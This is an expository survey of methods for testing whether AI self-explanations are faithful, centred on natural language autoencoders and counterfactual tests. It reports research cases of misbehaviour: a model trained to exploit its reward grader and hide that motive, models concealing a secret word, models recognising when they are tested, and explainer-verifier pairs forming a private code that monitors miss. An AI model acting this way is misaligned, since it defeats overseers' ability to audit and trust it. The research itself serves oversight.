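A serious objection to penalising leakage is that a complete argument normally implies its conclusion, so a capable reader can recover the answer from it. "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" leaks by the test Hase and colleagues use, as do nearly all human explanations in e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues say that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad, yet their training reward penalises this argument as it would a restatement of the answer. The explainer can avoid the penalty by leaving out a step the reader needs.

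A better aim is to neither reward nor penalise an explanation for stating the answer. RORA comes close: adding the answer to a human explanation of a StrategyQA question changed the score only from 0.115 to 0.119. But its small model flags words because they predict the label, and in natural language inference the words of a good reason can also predict the label. The word "not" may state a contradiction in one explanation and be essential to the reasoning in another, and an evaluator that has learned to ignore it will undervalue that reasoning.

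## A large worked example: describing a language model's activations in text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the loop of explainer and verifier to the internal states of commercial language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one copy of a model to describe its internal state in English and another copy to rebuild the state from the description. They call the pair a *natural language autoencoder*, after the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

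Here the verifier recovers an *activation* instead of a prediction. An activation is the hidden state at one word position in one layer, a list of several thousand numbers. The explainer therefore has no label to restate, and the check concerns the model's internal workings, which determine whether an explanation is faithful. But an activation depends entirely on the text the model has read up to that point. If a description repeated that text, the verifier, which is a copy of the model, could recompute the activation. Like input recovery, the method therefore rewards copied text and irrelevant detail. As Šekrst and Geld argue, a description can also identify an activation but be wrong about how it contributes to the model's answer.

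In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same method, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Chalnev acknowledges in the interim report that the reward favours any text that puts the verifier into a similar state, and that the descriptions were usually guesses about the surrounding words. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

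### From activation to text and back

One round of training works as follows.

1. The target model, which stays frozen, reads a text. The researchers save the activation h at one position, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. The explainer, called the *activation verbaliser*, is a full copy of the model. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the vector for a word would normally go. It then samples a description z of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words).
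3. The verifier, called the *activation reconstructor*, is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its last activation into an estimate, AR(z).
4. Both networks update to reduce the squared distance between the estimate and the original.

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

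The two networks update separately. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the true activation as the target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because no gradient can pass through the sampled words, and its reward is the negative squared distance. Both networks update on every batch, the arrangement most likely to produce a private code.

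To make results comparable between models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always outputting h̄ gave an average squared error of 0.5 and the trained reconstructor reduced it to 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The score only measures how closely the vectors match, so this would not mean that 70% of the description was true.

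Plain copies of the model are a poor starting point, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and so writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*, a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 had read only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what another model is computing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

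The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on two servers with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours. Generating the descriptions also takes a lot of compute, because each activation needs its own description of several hundred tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

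### What keeps the descriptions in English

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The two networks had evidently learned a private code, which a developer watching only the FVE would not have detected.

The warm start prevents this at the beginning of training, and a KL penalty is meant to prevent it later. As Šekrst and Geld describe it, the penalty grows as the verbaliser's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. It therefore preserves whatever the warm start taught. For example, the verbaliser kept producing the short paragraphs with bold headings that Claude used in its summaries throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily despite the penalty.

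Fluent text can still contain a code in its wording, such as a preference for certain synonyms. The usual test is to paraphrase the description, which should make the reconstruction much worse if it relies on such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Rewriting the descriptions to be coherent, or compressing them to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE substantially, but these rewrites also remove content, so the larger drops are weak evidence of a code.

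Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, using an outside model to rewrite the descriptions. The test measured how far a rewrite moved the reconstruction, as a fraction of how far it would move if the description were swapped for one of a different activation. Over 60 conversations, the median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of that distance. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, so the reconstructor depends more on word order than on the choice of words. However, 5% of the rewrites moved it by more than a quarter of the distance, and a reader could not have told which ones. The rewriting model also shares its early training with the verbaliser, so habits common to both could have survived the rewrite.

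Both results are good evidence against a code in the wording, but they can't rule out a code in the content. The sentence about black clothing, for example, would carry its signal just as well if it were paraphrased.

Something close to this can happen in an autoencoder. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) gave one a warm start on deliberately bad guesses, written by Claude, about what the activations contained. Reinforcement learning raised the share of plausible statements, by which they mean true ones, only from 0.08% to 0.7%. Yet the autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as one with a normal warm start; Denamganaï gives the scores as 0.68 and 0.70. The reconstructor had learned to recover activations from false statements in readable English. The warm start therefore largely determines what kind of thing the descriptions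 assert, as well as stabilising training, and a KL penalty tied to it would preserve bad assertions as strongly as good ones.

The other shortcut is to copy the context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote sentences from it, though quotation doesn't dominate. The verbaliser can't copy everything because the descriptions are shorter than the texts the activations came from.

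But copying even a short stretch of the original text can produce a high FVE. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for full autoencoders on other models. Bazzani and Mossing tried this because a verbaliser that received activations from 12 neighbouring positions had started to quote 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. That verbaliser's scores on their other tests didn't fall. Still, an FVE means little without a copying baseline like this, as does a recovery rate without a restatement baseline.

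### False claims that survive training

Descriptions often make false claims about the text, which anyone can check against the text itself. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more accurate than claims about details, and that claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. They also found that the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

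This is puzzling because another of their experiments suggests that true claims earn more reward, so training should favour them. The researchers deleted one claim at a time from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. However, the differences were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

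The result is much less puzzling if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject, which is how Šekrst and Geld interpret it. True claims about a text tend to be closest, followed by near misses and then unrelated inventions. The experiment also measures the effect of deleting each claim, not of replacing it with a true one. If a related but false detail helps the reconstruction at all, the verbaliser gets more reward for guessing than for leaving the detail out. Šekrst and Geld add that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment provides no evidence on claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

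In smaller models, the rate of unsupported claims may rise during training rather than stay flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models. A separate language model split each description into claims and checked whether the source text supported them. As the FVE rose, so did an index that combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects (the correlations were 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96 in the three models). By the end of training, 78% to 84% of claims failed the check, compared with 76% to 93% of claims from the four autoencoders Anthropic has released for open models. In Zhang and Turner's normally initialised autoencoder, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6%.

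Lek and colleagues used a strict check, in which a claim fails unless the text supports it. A description can also make claims about what might come next, which no preceding text could fully support. Differences in models and judges may therefore explain part of the disagreement with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. None of the three studies found that reconstruction training makes a normally initialised autoencoder more truthful.

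Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the squared error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly says that it points east or west. The description gives one bit of information because it halves the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single direction, and east and west average to zero. Its best expected squared error is 2 with or without the description, so the description gets no reward. This verifier can't represent the true distribution of activations given the text, which makes the lower bound on mutual information loose.

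Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between east and north, the description improves the estimate by ruling out north. The verbaliser's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes noise at many noise levels, and in this example it counts the full bit of information that the description provides.

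| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, squared error | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly, squared error | Questions about the text answered correctly, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The last two columns show how accurately a language model answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, using only the description. The descriptions stayed about as informative while making fewer unsupported claims, but most claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues note that the new reward also favours anything that helps predict the activation, whether or not the text supports it.

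A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing took autoencoders already trained with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more, adding a reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which read the source text and some sampled continuations and scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The added reward substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. The only clear drawback was that the verbaliser became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

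With a factuality reward applied throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague, even though the scoring instructions were to give vague statements almost no credit. One source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The one trained with the factuality reward throughout described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting", which is hard to fault but gives the reader little information.

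The factuality reward also covers only claims about the text. The judge is instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state because nobody can check them, so more careful training can't fix this limitation. The extra training therefore makes descriptions look more reliable without testing the claims an auditor most wants to rely on. It is not known whether accuracy about the text carries over to those claims.

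### Identifying an activation and describing it correctly

Denamganaï distinguishes two abilities that a reconstruction score conflates. *Identification* is matching a description to its activation. *Discrimination* is telling a true description of an activation from a false but otherwise similar one. Training rewards identification and never compares two descriptions of the same activation.

To measure both, Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a judge. It produced an activation from each candidate description and selected the candidate whose activation was closest to the real one. This is a generous test, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and an ordinary reader has no real activation to compare with.

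The identification test compared the original description for each of 40 conversations with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The original won all 320 comparisons. Chalnev had earlier found a similar result with a pool of 1,000 activations, where the nearest match to the reconstruction was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev concluded that this "mostly confirms that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

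In the discrimination test, an outside model changed a single claim in each description. In one case, it changed the user's question about trademark compliance to one about copyright and left every other word the same. The original description scored better in only 60.2% of these comparisons, which covered 35 conversations. The 95% interval is 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing, which would give 50%. The next table shows how much each change increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation.

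| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

The reconstructor's output was already about 22° from the real activation before any change. A false claim increased this error only slightly, and a harmless paraphrase increased it about thirty times as much.

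This experiment may make discrimination look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the verbaliser's own description is true and the edited version false. But Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the model Denamganaï studied, were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was already false, then both claims are false, and a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer either. A fairer version would edit only claims that someone had first checked against the conversation. The method would still be inadequate, because an autoencoder whose original claims are mostly wrong is no better for an auditor than one that can't distinguish right claims from wrong ones.

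Other evidence suggests that the text does carry specific information. Lek and colleagues generated descriptions for pairs of closely related texts with opposite answers to some question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability an outside reader gave to the right answer when shown the matching description and when shown the other one. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps. So the descriptions of similar activations differ in ways that help a reader who took no part in training. This is compatible with a weak reconstructor score for any single claim, because the verbaliser can often get a distinction right even though the reward hardly penalises it for getting one wrong.

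Much of that information may come from the text the model was reading rather than from anything the model did with it. In work that Denamganaï summarises, Audrey Anurin found that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions written by another model's verbaliser, with a loss in accuracy equal to about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This is some evidence against private codes, because the reconstructor serves as a held-out verifier. But a summary of the conversation would also work for both models, and Anurin concludes that common-sense summaries of the context account for much of the reconstruction.

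### Editing a description to steer the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

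The researchers then edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. The difference is a vector that should represent the change from rabbit to mouse. They added it, suitably scaled, to the model's real activation at the line break:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × (difference / its length)

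With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the entire activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Haiku 3.5 at a layer where previous research had located the planning.

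The result shows that the reconstructor turns words into directions that affect the model's behaviour. But the researchers point out that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model was asked for an odd number while its system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, an edit that contained no number, and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common than when they steered with a random vector. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, however, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

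Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second experiment as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to the choice, but think it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers. Any of these would respond to steering in the same way. A vector made from the words "even is penalised" might also act much as those words would in a prompt.

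The rabbit description also included invented details, such as a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. A useful control would be to edit one of these details and steer with that edit. If the output changed just as predictably, a successful edit would be weak evidence that the original claim was true.

### What the descriptions are worth in an audit

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement accompanying the research paper, says that its researchers read the descriptions for themes instead of relying on single ones, and try to confirm findings by other means. With this approach, an auditor loses some time when a claim is false, but may get from a true one a question that nobody would have thought to ask.

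An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and in one transcript before the prompt contained any plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had a question translated into English but an answer left in the original language, and they searched for such examples and found them. The evidence for this finding is the training data, so it would hold even if every description had been wrong in its details.

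They also tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover this motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for inspecting the model. The choice of layer also mattered a great deal, since the text from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's particular biases but never the motive that connected them.

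The hardest case to judge is *evaluation awareness*, when a model recognises that it is being tested. Descriptions suggested such awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The figure was 16% in a test of whether a model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It fell or stayed level when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away.

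Šekrst and Geld object that these checks establish only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. A state that responded to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would differ in the same way. The objection seems right about the word "believes", but the weaker finding is still useful to an auditor who wants to know which tests a model can distinguish from real use.

Outside the original paper, the evidence for usefulness is mixed. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group or native language, or when a book was written. For almost every way of phrasing the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions brought out information that was present in the small model's activations but missing from its answers to direct questions. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor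 with a stronger model might not have needed the descriptions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and used a released verbaliser to describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models, even though the verbaliser had never been trained on differences.

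When the question has a fixed set of answers, simpler tools can do better. In Chalnev's experiments, a linear classifier identified a text's sentiment from the activation 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a language model that read the description. For arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the right number, although a linear classifier could identify the first digit from the activation every time. An autoencoder is most useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for.

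More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their evaluations over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, averaging over 12 runs, and all of the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved mathematics problems and when a book was written, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. Scores for recovering a concealed word continued to improve for most of the training. Scores on the test closest to faithfulness, which was to identify whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, stayed flat. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details which help an auditor but contribute little to the reconstruction may be replaced by details that contribute more. A developer should therefore use tests that resemble the intended use, not the FVE, to decide when to stop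 training.

Treating descriptions as hypotheses also depends on having some other way to check them. For the Russian answers, the researchers could search the training data. Šekrst and Geld point out that for a hidden objective or strategic deception in a production model, the cases that motivate the method, there may be nothing comparable to search. They propose that auditors separate claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and mark the latter as untested until someone has changed the activation and seen the predicted effect. They would also accompany every description with the rate of false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

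## Testing whether a recoverable explanation is also faithful

So far, the verifier has scored each explanation only on the input it explains. An explainer that can see the label can always pass this check, even if the stated reason played no part in the prediction, as with the predictor that relies on the word "nothing".

A predictor that compared the premise with the hypothesis could give the same labels and get the same explanations and scores. The two predictors would differ only on other inputs, such as the pair in which the adult puts down the stick, so a test of faithfulness needs to include such inputs.

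### Predicting answers to changed inputs

If an explanation accurately reports what produced an answer, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. Researchers call this property *counterfactual simulatability*. Yanda Chen and colleagues formalised it for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) and measured how often an observer given a model's explanation could predict its answers to changed questions.

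*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that this figure doesn't show how well the observer would have done without the explanation. The changed questions can also test knowledge that the explanation doesn't cover. In one example, a model reasons that a hummingbird (2 grams) is heavier than a pea (1 gram), and the changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know how much the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

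Newer designs have the observer predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using both people and language models as observers, and found that the explanations helped. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two phases to compare free-text rationales with lists of important features put into words.

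*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies the design to 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For heart disease, the design works as follows.

1. The model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features.
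3. An observer, which is another language model, reads both descriptions and the model's first answer, and predicts the model's answer for the second patient.
4. The observer predicts again with the explanation.

The explanation concerns only the first patient, so the observer can't simply read the second answer from it. The score is the *normalised simulatability gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

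normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the observers' accuracy from 74.00% to 81.38%. That is 7.38 of a possible 26 points, or a normalised gain of 28.4%. A negative gain means the explanations misled the observers more often than they helped. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over five observers. The last column is the share of cases in which all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

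| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All observers misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

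All 18 models had positive gains overall, but the gains varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. A backward verifier would have accepted the first explanation, because the principle supports driving on.

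Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, but the measured gain was 35.6%.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the model's knowledge of itself. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in the other families it fell by between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The researchers take the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the replacements still provided at least 88% of the gain, probably because most capable models know which features matter for heart disease. An explainer can therefore achieve most of the gain without access to the process it describes. This isn't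 evidence against the explanations, since an outsider's explanation can be accurate.

Some of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the observers. Without explanations, one observer, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a changed answer in 35.4% of the cases where the model's answer had stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 18.2%. Text that just made the original answer seem firm might have produced part of this drop.

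The result also depends on the observer's own ability. Calculated from the published accuracies, the normalised gain is about 34% with Qwen 3 32B as the observer and 23% with the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash. In the experiments by Poché and colleagues, observers mostly did the task themselves, so a misleading explanation didn't necessarily lower their scores. One method associated the class "dentist" with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another treated academic words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Observers averaged 0.712 with either method. The researchers recommend including more of the model's errors in the test, because an observer can't predict those just by doing the task well.

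### Testing unplanned behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to odd behaviour that arose in ordinary use. Their system samples 30 responses to each prompt, mostly from real conversations, and an investigator model flags unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

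Each experiment yields a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The researchers counted a claim as true if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common after the edit, and as false if the change was 15 points or smaller. An observer, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged such claims from the conversation, with or without tools that read the model's activations.

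One of the three tools was a natural language autoencoder. None of them improved the observer's predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had an effect. Training for recoverability had evidently not produced the causal information required for this test.

The result doesn't show that the information is missing from the activations. The observer already had the whole conversation, and nobody knows how accurate a perfect observer could be without running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues also argue that the tools may do better with deliberately altered models, where a hidden word or motive stands out because it isn't in the prompt.

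### Inserting words and rebuilding inputs

A developer can also test an explanation without an observer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained an editor to insert words into an input until the model's prediction changed. If the model's explanation for its new prediction mentions none of the inserted words, the explanation fails the test.

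In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing with a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answers neutral. When the editor inserts "blue" before "suit", the answer changes to contradiction. The new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", supports that label but doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

Atanasova and colleagues tested four kinds of explainer, all built on the small language model T5-base. They combined the editor with random insertions and found failures for 31% to 37% of inputs in e-SNLI and 49% to 59% in a set of commonsense questions. They warn that these percentages are not estimates of overall unfaithfulness, because the test covers only insertions that change the answer and a more thorough search could find more failures. An insertion might also change the answer indirectly, by making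 the model rely on other words in the input.

An explanation passes the test if it contains even one inserted word, so a model can pass by mentioning everything. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses a later measure, Phi-CCT, that prevents this. Phi-CCT also includes insertions that leave the answer unchanged, and measures the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 100 insertions change the answer and 100 don't. If the model mentions 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, the correlation is 0.6. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores zero.

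Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether an explanation's reasons are sufficient for the prediction by building new inputs from those reasons. One model labelled a premise-hypothesis pair neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis. The model labelled this new pair entailment, so the stated reason did not lead it to its original answer.

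This *input reconstruction* test resembles backward verification with the predictor as its own verifier. It can expose a hidden shortcut because the rebuilt input contains only the stated reasons. If the new pair were "The adult is holding a stick" and "The adult's hands are empty", the word "nothing" would be gone, and the predictor that relies on it would have no cue to predict contradiction.

For e-SNLI, the researchers could rebuild only 39% to 45% of inputs, because the explanation had to fit a known template and yield two complete sentences. Failures made up 7.7% to 9.7% of the full test set, or roughly 17% to 24% of the rebuilt inputs. A failure is weaker evidence here than in the insertion test, because the rebuilt pair may be an unnatural input or lack context that the explanation left unstated.

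### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank object that all such tests only compare a model's outputs with each other. A model could compute its answers and explanations separately, even with different parameters, and still keep them consistent on every edited input. A deceptive model might do this deliberately. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore say that the tests measure *self-consistency*, which is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it.

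They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that faithfulness metrics can disagree enough to change which explanations a developer would select. Tests of different properties needn't agree, but a developer shouldn't report any one of them as a general faithfulness score.

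Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It estimates these contributions by hiding random parts of the input and recording how the probability of each output word changes. They call CC-SHAP only a small step towards measuring faithfulness. The explanation "Someone holding a stick can't have nothing in hand" might depend heavily on the word "nothing", as the prediction does, and still misdescribe how the predictor used that word.

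One reply to the objection is that an input edit can identify a cause without revealing the mechanism. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* argues that if two prompts differ only by an inserted word, any change in the answer is due to that word. This holds when the model's output isn't random. If the answer changes, an explanation that omits the word leaves out a real influence, whatever happened inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not internal computation.

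That reply seems right but limited. It makes a failed test informative, and it lets a passed test support claims about what would change the answer, but not claims about beliefs, plans or the steps of a computation.

A second reply comes from comparing the models' own explanations with those borrowed from other models. Merely plausible explanations should work equally well from either source, but the models' own did slightly better. However, Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two models to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves is therefore mixed.

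Researchers can get closer to the mechanism by changing the model itself. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes editing two copies of a model so that one treats Berlin as the capital of France and the other treats London as the capital. Both copies should answer no to the same question, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one copy is unfaithful to the other. A good faithfulness metric should distinguish the faithful explanation from the unfaithful one. Researchers can also intervene inside the model with activation patching, which showed that a rationale's hidden states affect a claim, or by steering with edited descriptions.

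Šekrst and Geld argue that, whatever the intervention, a check must be able to refute the explanation and must depend on something the explanation can't influence. A frozen predictor's answer to a new input meets both conditions. When training changes both the predictor and its explanations, the second condition may no longer hold.

### Planting or measuring the cause

If researchers plant a cause of a model's prediction, they know in advance something a faithful explanation should mention. In a 2023 test, Turpin and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a suggested answer. If a hint changes the model's answer and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning fails the test. Eftekharizadeh's experiment with the expert's choice used the same idea.

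Parcalabescu and Frank note that a model may not recognise that the hint influenced it, in which case it could hardly report that influence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that hint tests become uninformative as models stop following hints. Passing such a test is also only narrow evidence of faithfulness, since a model can correctly credit a professor's suggestion and misreport everything else that affected its answer.

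Researchers can also measure which part of an ordinary input matters most. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, replaced each word in turn with "[REDACTED]" and recorded how far the probability of the model's prediction fell:

influence of word w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

They then trained the model on explanations built from the most influential word. One style of explanation named the word, another redacted it from the sentence, and a third replaced it to reverse the prediction. An explanation passed if editing the input accordingly changed the model's answer.

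The experiments used two models based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and three classification tasks. The pass rate rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. For example, it rose from 12.0% to 30.0% when the smaller model explained sentiment predictions by naming one word. Training on correct task labels instead had little effect on the pass rate, so the improvement came from the explanations.

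Even the explanations constructed for training passed in only 34.2% of cases, so a pass rate of 30% is less poor than it sounds. Most of the predictions did not depend on any single word, so no one-word explanation of them could pass. When a prediction depends on several words, the test can't distinguish a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.

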